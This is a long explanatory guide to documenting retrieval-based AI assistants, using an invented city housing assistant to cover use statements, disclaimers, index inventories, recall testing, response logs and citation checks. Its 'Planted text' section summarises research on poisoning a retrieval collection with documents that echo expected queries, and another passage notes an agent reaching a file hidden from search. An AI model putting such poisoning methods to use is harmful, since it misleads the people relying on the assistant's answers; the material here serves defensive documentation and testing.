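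According to Windows Latest (2026), Microsoft replied that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's launch as a search companion in Bing and was "no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today". The company said it would change the phrase in the next update.

The older documents support only part of this explanation. Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* described the services as "for entertainment purposes" and told people not to use them for "advice of any kind". But a later version of those terms also covered Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook.com, so the wording had already spread to office software. When Microsoft rewrote its terms in October 2025 to make them "clearer and simpler", it evidently edited the passage and kept the claim, adding "only" after "entertainment purposes" and narrowing "advice of any kind" to "important advice".

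The line about entertainment in Microsoft's Copilot terms was still online on 10 April 2026. The Microsoft Services Agreement is a separate, general contract for the company's consumer products. The *Summary of Changes to the Microsoft Services Agreement* (Microsoft, 2026) lists a renamed Copilot section and a clarification of which versions it covers, both effective from 30 September, but does not mention the entertainment line. The November Transparency Note describes Copilot as a way to get from an idea to "finished work" and does not mention entertainment as its purpose.

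### The Air Canada chatbot

In a dispute over a fare, Air Canada tried to deny responsibility for an answer its chatbot had given a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI.

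According to the chatbot, passengers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, which excluded requests made after the trip.

Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. After months of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply in February 2023. An employee admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

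Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its information was misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. Air Canada raised three main defences:

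- It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.
- It argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.
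- It relied on terms in its tariff, the contract for its flights, but did not submit the relevant part. Rivers therefore found that it had not proved a contractual defence.

He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

People sometimes read too much into this case. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Rivers based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between a company and its customer, and a public housing office has a different relationship with its residents. He also had no disclaimer to rule on, so he did not decide whether a clear warning beside the answer would have made it unreasonable to rely on the chatbot.

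The case is still a useful warning for anyone who writes a use statement. Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's fares, a question no sensible list of exclusions would have ruled out. If the housing assistant quotes the old income rule and links to a page with the July version, the office will be in much the same position as Air Canada. It cannot declare an ordinary question out of scope after the assistant has answered it wrongly.

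### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer can give users a fact they need when they can act on it. For example, "Only a caseworker can decide whether you qualify" does this if it appears next to the answer. Disclaimers in contracts can also settle who bears which risks, and they give a provider grounds for suspending people who break the rules. How far a court will enforce them depends on the country, the wording and the customer.

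A disclaimer does not make a system's answers more accurate or show a buyer how often they are wrong. No filter can enforce "don't rely on this" either, because people rely on an answer after reading it, outside the software. If a website invites residents to "ask us anything about your benefits", many will do so without reading the terms.

One way to judge a disclaimer is by whether users can obey it and still use the product as advertised. Copilot's entertainment disclaimer fails this test. OpenAI's terms, which TechRound also quotes, do better. They tell users not to treat output as their "sole source of truth" or as a substitute for professional advice, and users can follow that instruction while using ChatGPT for serious work.

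### A testable statement for the housing assistant

Here is a replacement for the integrator's two vague sentences. All the details and results are invented.

> Members of the public use this assistant on the city housing office's website to look up housing rules and the forms they need. It answers in English and Spanish, using the office's 1,200 policy documents. The office has not tested other languages and tells residents this in a notice above the chat box. Residents may use the answers to decide what to report to the office and when. The assistant must not state or predict whether a household qualifies for housing or a benefit, will keep it or has to repay it, even if the resident supplies all the facts. Instead, it explains the rule and offers to contact a caseworker. The system prompt and an output filter enforce this. Questions about joint tenancies go to caseworkers because the assistant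 answered only 31 of 50 such questions correctly. The office tested version 3.2 in October 2026 on 600 questions that residents had sent in. Caseworkers rated 540 answers correct and 24 wrong, and the assistant passed the other 36 questions to caseworkers.

The ban on eligibility decisions is the main exclusion, so it also needs examples close to the boundary:

| Question | Acceptable answer | Answer that breaks the rule |
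|---|---|---|
| "Do I have to report my daughter's wages?" | "You must report any change in household income within 30 days." | "Yes, but you will keep your benefit." |
| "There are three of us and we earn €2,100 a month. Do we qualify?" | "The income limit for three people is €2,300. Other rules also apply, and a caseworker decides." | "Yes, you are below the limit." |

The second question is hard because a resident can compare €2,100 with €2,300 herself and may well conclude that she qualifies. The office could stop the assistant from quoting limits, but then the assistant would no longer explain the rules. Quoting the limit and mentioning the other conditions is probably better, and the examples show that choice to whoever tests the system.

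An auditor can now send in questions that ask for a decision and count how often the assistant gives one. If it gives none in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 trials. If 2,000 of the 20,000 monthly questions ask about eligibility, up to about 20 residents a month could still receive a decision that the assistant has no authority to make. The office should decide before the test how many such decisions it will accept, and record that number beside the exclusion.

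## Describing the documents the system can retrieve

The use statement for the housing assistant mentions "the office's 1,200 policy documents". An auditor can't tell from this phrase whether the July income rule is among them, whether the old rule is still there, or how often the search finds the right one. Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that the risks of this kind of assistant often depend less on its model than on who can access the document database, which sources it connects to and how it caches earlier results.

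### From 1,200 documents to five passages

Someone first has to decide which documents belong in the collection. Software then extracts their text and splits it into passages, because an 80-page handbook covers too many subjects to match against one question. But if one passage ends with "Report any change in income within 30 days" and the next begins with an exception for children in full-time education, the model may get the rule without the exception. Many developers let neighbouring passages overlap for this reason.

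Next, the software builds one index, or often two. A keyword index lists which passages contain each word, and the search gives rare words more weight. Keyword search works well for form numbers and exact terms, but it may miss a passage about "earnings of household members" when a resident types "my daughter's wages".

A vector index can find passages that are close in meaning to a question. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The same model turns the question into a vector, and the search looks for the passages whose vectors are closest to it. The weakness of this method is that two versions of the same rule have almost identical vectors, even if one is no longer in force.

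Many systems use both indexes and merge the rankings. A common method gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points for its place in each ranking and adds the points. A passage that comes first by keywords and fourth by vectors gets 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320 points. One that comes second in both gets 2/62 = 0.0323 points and ranks slightly higher.

If some documents are confidential, a permission filter removes the passages that the user may not see. It should run before the system picks its top five passages. If it runs afterwards and removes three of them, the model receives only two. Finally, the system passes the top passages to the model along with the question.

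### What to record at each step

The entries for the housing assistant are invented.

| Entry | Housing assistant | Problem it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion rule | Published rules on rent, income reporting, waiting lists and tenancies; no drafts or case files | A topic with no coverage, or a document that shouldn't be there |
| Owner | Income rules: head of the benefits team | A conflict that nobody has the authority to settle |
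| Licence | 1,160 documents by the office, 40 from a ministry under an open licence | Text the office may not reuse |
| Date and version | Income rule, version 7, in force since 1 July 2026, replaces version 6 | An outdated policy that is still in the index |
| Language | 900 documents in English, 300 in Spanish | Rules that Spanish speakers can't find |
| Passage size | Up to 300 words, with an overlap of 50 | A rule cut off from its exception |
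| Embedding model and ranking | Name and version of the model; keyword and vector rankings merged | Different results after an upgrade |
| Passages returned | Five | A right document stuck in sixth place |
| Access rules | Public documents only; two named employees can add or edit them | A confidential document, or planted text |
| Refresh and deletion | New documents searchable within 24 hours; withdrawn ones leave the index and all caches the same day | Old text that the system still uses |

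The owner, licence, date, version and language differ between documents, so they belong in a spreadsheet with one row for each document, while the rest of the description fits on a page.

Staff should export the spreadsheet from the index, not from the folder where they keep the files. A document can be in the folder but missing from the index because the software couldn't read it. It can also stay in the index long after someone has deleted the file.

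Published documentation rarely gives this much detail. Microsoft's application card for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, states that Copilot uses keyword and semantic (meaning-based) indexes, accesses only data the user can already access, and gets web content through Bing. The card doesn't give the passage size, the embedding model, a refresh schedule or any measure of how often the search finds the right document. Microsoft can't list its customers' files, but it could publish these details.

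### Outdated and conflicting documents

A search can't easily tell old versions of a document from new ones. In *VersionRAG* (2025), Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues tested this with 547 questions about five UK Acts of Parliament, using a collection that held 355 versions of the Acts. Four language models answered 21% to 26% of the questions correctly with ordinary retrieval, and 68% to 75% with a system that tracked versions and the changes between them.

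A simple system may achieve much of this gain. In a parallel test on software manuals, Stuhlmann and colleagues labelled each passage with its document and version and searched only the version the question was about. One model answered 85.5% of the questions correctly this way, compared with 40.5% with ordinary retrieval. Most of the questions were deliberately about versions, so the difference would probably be smaller with residents' everyday questions. But the result is still a good reason to store the version with every passage as well as in a spreadsheet.

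Giving the model dates and relying on it to sort out the versions works less well. For *HoH* (2025), Ouyang, Pan and colleagues built a search engine over current and past versions of Wikipedia articles. The top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. When they changed the ranking to favour recent documents, the share of questions with an outdated document fell to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, to 70%.

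Ouyang and colleagues then gave the models one passage with the right answer and two irrelevant ones. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, answered 93% of questions perfectly. When they added one outdated passage, the share of perfect answers fell to 81%, and the share of wrong or misleading answers rose from 4% to 15%. They had told the model the current date and when each document was last modified. Newer models may do better, but the housing office shouldn't assume they will.

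The office can't delete every old rule either, because a resident who appeals against a decision from March needs the rule that applied in March. If the office keeps both versions, the search has to check which one applies. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of systems that store information for AI agents, distinguishes between marking a policy as revoked and checking at retrieval whether it is still valid. The deletion entry should state whether the system does both.

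Two current documents can also contradict each other. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia conflict with another fact in it. An office's policies may be more consistent than an encyclopedia with thousands of volunteer editors, but the office won't know unless someone checks them.

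When retrieved sources conflict, the model's response should depend on the kind of conflict. If one source is out of date, the model should use the newer one. If experts disagree, it should describe both views. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues ran 458 queries through Google Search, and trained annotators classified any conflicts in the results. Six model setups, all from 2025 or earlier, handled the results appropriately in 59% to 68% of cases. When told the kind of conflict, they did so in 88% to 91%.

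The office can provide some of this information in advance. Its inventory could state, for example, that the income rule takes precedence over the general handbook, and the integrator could add that to the system prompt. If two documents have equal status, their owners have to settle the conflict.

### Documents the user should not see

Even if an assistant respects existing permissions, as is commonly promised, those permissions may be wrong. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026), John describes how employees can often open far more files than anyone intended, through public links, company-wide sites and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. This matters more with an assistant because it can find a sensitive file in seconds, when it used to take hours of searching.

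Controls also fail. John reports that in February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged a coding error that had let Copilot Chat summarise emails marked confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though customers had set up policies to prevent this.

The documentation should explain how the system enforces access, because a setting that hides documents from search may not restrict access to them. *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn't Stop Your Agents* (Heil, 2026) describes a test in which two consultants used such a setting on a SharePoint site. The ordinary search no longer found a file there, but an AI agent did, because the account still had permission to open it.

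Some developers have tried letting a language model decide which documents each user may see. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for this approach on synthetic data, so roughly one decision in seven was wrong, and says that it isn't ready for deployment. A conventional permission check gives the same result every time, and an auditor can test it with a few accounts.

Sometimes the person asking isn't the only one who will read the answer. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue that retrieved content must be "explicitly authorized" for everyone involved in the interaction. For instance, an assistant drafting a caseworker's reply to a resident should use only documents that both the caseworker and the resident may see.

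The housing assistant has no logins, so anything in its collection is effectively public, and only the inclusion rule can keep a document from residents. If someone adds the caseworkers' internal guidance on suspected fraud, no later filter will stop residents from reading it.

### Planted text

If outsiders can add text to a collection, they can write it to match the questions they expect. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), Sung, Zhou and colleagues tested this on two public collections with 623 queries. For each query, they planted five documents that repeated its wording, with other text added. The planted documents made up only 0.10% of the first collection and 0.14% of the second. With keyword and vector rankings merged, at least one planted document reached the top ten for every query in the first collection and for 91% of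 queries in the second. When they planted only one document per query, it reached the top ten for 100% of queries in the first collection and 89% in the second.

The attackers in this test knew the exact query, which real attackers usually won't, but a rough guess can be enough. For longer queries in the first collection, planted documents containing four randomly chosen words from the query reached the top ten 90% of the time, and those containing two words did so 40% of the time. Many residents ask the housing office similar questions, so their wording wouldn't be hard to guess.

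These figures show that a tiny share of the collection can take up much of the text given to the model. They are not rates of wrong answers, because Sung and colleagues didn't test whether a model would rely on the planted text.

The housing office is fairly safe as long as two named employees control its collection. It would be less safe if it added a residents' forum or pages from outside advice groups. The record of who can add or edit documents should also show who can change their labels. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG systems, points out that an employee who accidentally changes a label can make an important document impossible to find.

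### Measuring the search with recall at k

The simplest way to test the search is to ask it questions for which you already know the right document. Recall at *k* is the share of those questions for which the right document appears in the top *k* results.

Suppose the office takes 200 questions from residents, and caseworkers note the right document for each. They should do this before they see any search results, or they may favour documents the search already finds. The right document is among the top five results for 184 questions, so recall at five is 184/200 = 92%. (All the figures for the office are invented.) With a sample of this size, the true figure is probably between 87% and 95%.

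The 16 misses are more informative when the office sorts them by topic:

| Topic | Questions | Right document in top five | Recall at five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 70 | 68 | 97% |
| Income reporting | 60 | 58 | 97% |
| Waiting lists | 50 | 47 | 94% |
| Joint tenancies | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| All | 200 | 184 | 92% |

More than half the misses are about joint tenancies. Twenty questions are too few for a precise figure, but the search is clearly much worse on this topic. This also helps explain why the assistant answered only 31 of 50 such questions correctly in October. The model often never received the rule, so a better model wouldn't have helped much.

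The overall figure also depends on the mix of questions. With 50 questions on each topic and the same results within each, it would be about 86% instead of 92%, although the search would be no worse.

The next step is to find out where the missing documents ranked. Suppose that for two of the nine missed joint-tenancy questions, the right document ranked between sixth and tenth, and for the other seven it wasn't in the top 50. Returning ten passages would fix only the first two. The other seven might all depend on one policy that somebody scanned as an image, so the software found no text to index.

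A recall figure needs a definition next to it, because many questions have more than one relevant document. The usual formula is then the average of

(relevant documents in the top *k*) / (all relevant documents)

over all questions. The result can look very different from the share of questions with at least one relevant document. For one collection that Sung and colleagues used, keyword search had a recall at ten of only 15% before they planted anything, yet it found at least one relevant document for 68% of queries. The office should also state whether it counts documents or passages, since the search can find the right handbook and return the wrong page.

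High recall doesn't rule out the other failures. A search that returns both income rules counts as a success, so the office should also report how often an outdated document appears in the top five. Recall also can't be used to find topics missing from the collection, because every test question has a right document in the collection.

The office can find those gaps by sorting a few hundred recent questions by topic and looking for topics with no documents. If 15 residents asked about keeping pets and the collection has no documents on the subject, the inclusion rule should show whether the office left it out on purpose. An outdated document can be worse than none. When Ouyang and colleagues gave models only outdated information, the models often gave confident wrong answers. The models were more likely to answer that they didn't know when they had no relevant information.

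### More documents, different answers

Adding documents can change answers to questions that the system already handled. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) expanded a collection of web pages from one part to seven and kept the model, prompt and search method the same. They asked each of 400 questions twice with each version of the collection, to separate the effect of the new documents from the model's ordinary variation. On 40 questions, the two answers from the larger collection agreed with each other but differed from both answers from the smaller one.

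Accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, partly because gains and losses cancelled out. In 35 of the 40 cases, none of the answers matched the reference answer, so the change didn't affect the accuracy score. A sevenfold expansion is extreme, and adding 50 policies to the office's 1,200 would cause much less change. The office should still compare answers to the same questions before and after it rebuilds the index, and date its recall figures so that readers know which collection they describe.

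### When there is no fixed inventory

Some systems search material that nobody can list in advance, so their documentation has to describe how the search works and what its limits are.

For live web search, the documentation should name the search service and the domains the system may or may not use. It should also state how many results the model receives and whether it reads whole pages or only the snippets from the results page. Cattan and colleagues found that snippets often left out context that would have resolved an apparent conflict. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave several different years, but the full articles showed that the years referred to different events in the company's history.

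Web pages and rankings change, so the time of access matters too. Cattan and colleagues gave their models each result's address, title, snippet, relevant section and, where available, publication date. A provider could save these details in the response record, along with the time of access. It can still measure recall by running a fixed set of questions every month, but each result applies only to the date of that test.

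Users' own files need a different description, which can cover the accepted file types, the size limit and what happens to a file that is too long. If the system reads only the first 50 pages of a tenancy agreement, the resident should know that before asking about page 60. The description should also cover how long the system keeps the file and who else can search it. The provider can test the search by asking questions with known answers about sample files, including poor scans and phone photos.

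An agent that searches repeatedly is harder to describe because it writes its own queries, and each query may depend on earlier results. The documentation can list the sources the agent may search, the accounts and permissions it uses, the maximum number of searches and what makes it stop. Microsoft, for example, lets administrators restrict which websites Copilot's computer-using agent can visit. A customer that uses this control should record its own list of websites, because Microsoft's card can't contain it.

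Recall at five for a single search could be misleading here, since an agent may miss the right document at first and find it on the third try. It would be more useful to report how often any of the agent's searches finds the right document, along with the average number of searches. Ning and Li's experiment used only one search per question, and it is still unclear how changes to a collection affect agents that search repeatedly. An agent might correct a bad first result or base all its later searches on it.

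## Recording which documents informed each response

Recall at five measures how well the search works across hundreds of questions, but a resident's appeal concerns one answer. Suppose the housing assistant tells a resident in November that she need not report her daughter's wages, and the office demands repayment the following August. To find out what went wrong, the office has to know which version of the income rule the model received when it answered. Asking the assistant the same question in August won't help much, because the index, system prompt and model may all have changed.

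### Four sets of passages

"Which documents did this answer come from?" can refer to four different sets. The numbers for the housing assistant are invented.

| Set | Housing assistant | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The 50 best matches in the index | Search log |
| Placed before the model | The top five | The model's full input |
| Cited | Two | The answer |
| Changed the answer | One, possibly uncited | An experiment |

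As it produces an answer, the software can log which passages it retrieved, which it supplied to the model and which the answer cited. Finding out which passages changed the answer requires running the model again with different passages, so the software can't log that at the same time.

The pages a system retrieves can differ greatly from the pages it cites. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When ChatGPT searched the web, it received an average of 43 pages per prompt, but its responses cited only about four. Depending on the platform, up to about 5% of the cited pages were not among the search results. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands appear in AI search, also cautions against treating the displayed citations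 as a complete record of what a system retrieved.

Some systems shorten passages before the model reads them. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a method that replaces passages with summaries. An automatic checker accepted 86% of the citations when comparing them with the summaries, but only 12% when comparing them with the original text. Nobody had calibrated the checker against human judgements, so the true gap may be smaller. But the office should check citations against the original text, because that is what a resident sees when following a link.

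According to *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), in research tools with several agents, the model that writes the final report may draw on a plan and on short notes by other agents, and the notes usually have their own citations. The report can therefore cite a page that the writing model never received. Records for these tools have to include the notes as well as the pages.

### The response record, field by field

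Here is an invented record for the question about the daughter's wages:

| Field | Entry | What the office can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and time | K7QF-29XM; 12 November 2026, 21:42 | Which rules were in force |
| Question | Text after the privacy filter, with "[age removed]" where it cut something | Whether the filter removed a fact that mattered |
| Search query | "report wages household member" | Whether the search had enough to work with |
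| System version | Release 3.2, with the versions of the model, system prompt, filters and index | Whether a later fix covers this case |
| Passages retrieved | Identifier, document version, hash, rank and score of all 50 | Whether the right rule ranked sixth |
| Passages supplied | The five that went to the model, in order | What the model had to work with |
| Answer | The model's draft and the text the resident saw | Whether a filter changed it |
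| Citations | Each statement, paired with the passages it cites | Which statement lacks support |
| Filter outcomes | Input: one removal. Output: passed | Whether a filter worked as documented |
| Reviewer action | None | Whether a caseworker saw, changed or approved the answer |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text. Changing a single character changes the code, so the office can use the hash to show that an archived passage is exactly what the model received. But nobody can recover the passage from its hash, and withdrawn documents leave the index the same day, so the office needs a separate archive of old document versions.

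The citations field pairs passages with statements because a list of sources at the end of an answer doesn't show which source supports which sentence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that AI research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence, and that a log of the agent's actions is not enough. The citation should also point to a passage, not a whole document. In tests for *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), models reliably picked the right documents but had much more trouble finding the exact text that supported their answers.

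### What Article 12 requires

The AI Act's rule on logs is Article 12, which will apply to high-risk systems from the same dates as Articles 11 and 13. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which reproduces the text, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially;
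- the provider's monitoring after launch;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

The Act largely lets the provider decide which events these are. It gives a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Some compliance guides are misleading about this. *Record-Keeping*, draft guidance from the company BAUER GROUP, lists much the same four items as minimum requirements without mentioning that they apply only to remote biometric identification systems.

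Article 12 does not mention retrieved passages or citations, but a provider of a high-risk assistant could hardly investigate a wrong answer without them, so recording them fits the first purpose well. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, similarly matches the three purposes to logs of individual responses, version numbers for data and identifiers for each run.

Logging only the software may not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a conference paper, argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, careless delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. Inputs, outputs, timestamps and error messages don't reveal these. The paper's argument is an interpretation of the Act, not a rule, but it is a good reason to include the last field of the record. If a caseworker approved the answer about the wages, the office needs to know whether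 they opened the income rule first.

The housing assistant is probably not high-risk, so Article 12 wouldn't bind the office or the integrator. They can still use its three purposes to decide what to log.

### What standard logging leaves out

Many developers use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives software a common format for recording what it does, rather than design a log from scratch. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines names for the details of each model call and each search. Each of these operations has its own timed record, called a span. The conventions are still in "Development" status, so they can change, and they have moved to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page. The span for retrieval is quite new. Greptime (2026), a database company, dates it to version 1.40.

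A developer who follows the conventions gets a good part of the record above:

| Detail | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Type of operation and name of the AI provider | Required for model calls |
| Model requested | Required if available |
| Model that responded, settings, amount of text processed | Recommended |
| Search query, and retrieved documents with identifiers and scores | Opt-in |
| System prompt, messages to the model, its output | Opt-in |

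"Opt-in" means the software records these details only if someone turns this on. A team that accepts the defaults would know in August which model answered the resident, but not which documents it received. Neither the model-call table nor the retrieval table has a field for citations. The conventions specify only an identifier and a score for each document, so developers have to add the version and hash themselves. Without them, an identifier is of little use once someone has edited the document.

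### Privacy and retention limits

OpenTelemetry made these fields optional partly because, it warns, messages are likely to contain personal data. An earlier version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required logging tools that capture prompts and answers to offer a way to turn this off, partly for privacy. The resident's question alone reveals her daughter's age and that she works, and other residents will write about debts, illness or violence at home.

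EU data protection law requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. But as BAUER GROUP notes, Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. The resident's demand for repayment arrived after nine months, so logs kept for only six would not have helped.

Records should be kept until the last date on which someone could need them. If the office can demand repayment up to 12 months after an answer, and residents then have three months to appeal, it should keep the question and answer for 15 months and then delete them. It can keep technical fields such as passage identifiers, index versions and filter outcomes for longer, provided nobody can link them to a person. Replacing the question with its hash would not make it anonymous, because someone could hash likely questions and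 look for a match.

If the privacy filter removes an age before the system stores the question, nobody can later read the original. Unless the filter also marks the removal, nobody will notice that it spoiled the search. The marker "[age removed]" is a compromise that records what kind of information is missing but not the age itself.

Residents also need a way to find their own records, since the assistant has no logins. It could show a reference with every answer for the resident to quote in an appeal. The reference has to be long and random, or people could read each other's questions by guessing references.

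### Citation recall and citation precision

With complete records, the office can measure how good the citations are. The usual measures come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*:

citation recall = (statements fully supported by their citations) / (all statements that need support)

citation precision = (citations that support their statement) / (all citations)

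Citation recall is unrelated to recall at *k*, which measures how well the search performs. Liu and colleagues argued that every statement about the outside world needs support, even if it seems obvious, because readers differ in what they find obvious.

Suppose the assistant gives this invented answer:

| Statement | Citations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "You must report a change in household income within 30 days." | Income rule, version 7 | Supported; the citation is sound |
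| "Wages count as household income once a member turns 18." | Income rule, version 7; benefits handbook | Supported; both citations are sound |
| "You can report the change online or by post." | Reporting form | Supported; the citation is sound |
| "The office will confirm your report within five working days." | Notes to the form | Not supported; the notes promise a confirmation but give no deadline |

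Three of the four statements have full support, so citation recall is 75%. Four of the five citations are sound, so citation precision is 80%.

The notes to the form support half of the last statement, but this does not count here under the rules that Liu and colleagues used. Those rules count partial support only when a statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does. For instance, if one source links cycling to a healthier heart and another links it to lower cholesterol, both count as sound citations for a sentence that mentions both benefits.

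The office should report both recall and precision, because a system can easily raise one at the expense of the other. An assistant that attached all 1,200 documents to every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. If it cited sources only for its safest sentence, precision would be high and recall low.

Citation recall also differs from groundedness, the degree to which the supplied passages support a response. If an uncited passage among the five contained the five-day deadline, the last statement would be grounded, but the resident couldn't verify it from the link. Neither is a measure of truth, so an answer that correctly cites version 6 of the income rule scores 100% on both, even though the rule changed in July.

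### What audits of AI citations have found

In an early audit in February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search products, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and 34 trained annotators judged the results. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision). Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity, and precision from 63.6% for YouChat to 89.5% for Bing Chat.

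The annotators still found the answers helpful, rating them 4.5 out of 5 on average. The products with the least accurate citations got the highest ratings. Liu and colleagues suspected this was because some products copied text from web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant. The study covered only four products, so the pattern could also be a coincidence.

The audit covers these products only as they were in early 2023. The newer figures from Amani and colleagues come from real conversations and from tests of 2026 models on 1,000 prompts. They broke responses into single claims and had a language model check each claim against the text of the web pages:

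- The citation right after the claim supported 30% to 46% of claims, depending on the platform and the setting. Other citations in the same response supported some of the rest.
- On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, pages that the search had returned but the response never cited supported between 14% and 53% of claims.
- At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page that the search had returned or the response had cited.

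Invented links were rare, at 1% to 2% of citations. The unsupported claims were also less accurate. For ChatGPT, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by their own citation. The model that judged whether citations supported claims agreed with people in 93% of cases, but its quality ratings, including for factuality, were less reliable.

These results don't show whether citations have improved since 2023, because Liu and colleagues had people judge whole sentences, while Amani and colleagues had a model judge smaller claims. It seems safe to conclude that a reader who checks only the nearest link will still often fail to find the claim there.

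### Why a supporting citation may be unfaithful

A model can correctly cite a page that supports a claim without having used that page to write the claim. For example, it may have learned during training that housing offices often give people 30 days to report a change. It could write "30 days" from memory and then cite the income rule because the rule contains the same number.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Citation recall and precision measure only whether the document supports the statement.

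Whether the model took the deadline from the income rule or from memory matters much more to the people who run the assistant than to the resident. If the rule does give her 30 days, she can check that and act on it either way. But if the office shortens the deadline to 14 days, a model that reads the rule will switch to 14, while a model that relies on memory may go on writing 30. Citation checks done before the change would not have shown this difference, because both models would have passed them equally well.

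Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 2024 model that its developer, Cohere, had trained to cite sources. The model first answered questions from a collection of real Google searches, using five documents for each. The researchers then took short phrases that had received a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents and asked again. The model cited an unrelated document with the added phrase in 12% of cases (116 of 936). It cited the document in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55% when it had already cited the document for something else.

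The 57% is the share of planted phrases that led to a citation under the most favourable conditions, though people sometimes quote it as the share of all citations that are unfaithful. Once a relevant document about penguins contains the words "Emperor penguin", citing it is not absurd. The 12% is harder to justify because those documents were chosen at random. Both results come from one model, which is now old.

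### Testing which passages changed the answer

The most direct test is to remove one passage at a time, generate the answer again and compare it with the original. For five passages, this takes five extra runs of the model. The office should also repeat the run with all five passages, because the answer's wording may vary even when the input stays the same.

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) combined this test with the citations. They label a cited passage "used" if removing it changes the response, and a "hallucinated citation" if removing it makes little difference. They also class uncited passages as influential or not. In their worked example, a small model was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It received ten documents, answered correctly and cited exactly the right two. But the test classed one of those two as having little influence, and seven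 of the eight uncited documents as influential.

This example shows how easily the test can mislead. Faizan and Alharthi scored influence from 0 to 1, mostly by how many words changed, and the average over the ten documents was 0.97. Removing almost any document therefore changed nearly all the wording, which probably has more to do with an unstable model than with seven hidden sources. Comparing the facts in each answer would be more informative than comparing the words. The test also required about 11 runs per question for ten documents, so Faizan and Alharthi switched it off for their full set of 7,405 questions.

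It is cheaper to keep the original answer and calculate how likely the model would have been to write it without a given passage:

effect of a passage = log(probability of the answer with all passages) − log(probability without that passage)

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the effect is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If it stays at 0.8, the effect is zero. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) points out that each calculation takes a single pass through the model and that the passes can run at the same time. But developers of closed models often don't give customers the probabilities needed for these calculations.

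Removing one passage at a time also fails when two passages contain the same fact. If the income rule and the handbook both give the 30-day deadline, the model can still find it in one when the other is removed, so both seem unimportant.

ContextCite deals with this better. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed it to estimate the effect of every sentence in the model's input:

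1. Remove a random selection of sentences, so that each has an even chance of staying in.
2. Calculate how likely the model is to give the original answer without them.
3. Repeat this at least 32 times with different selections.
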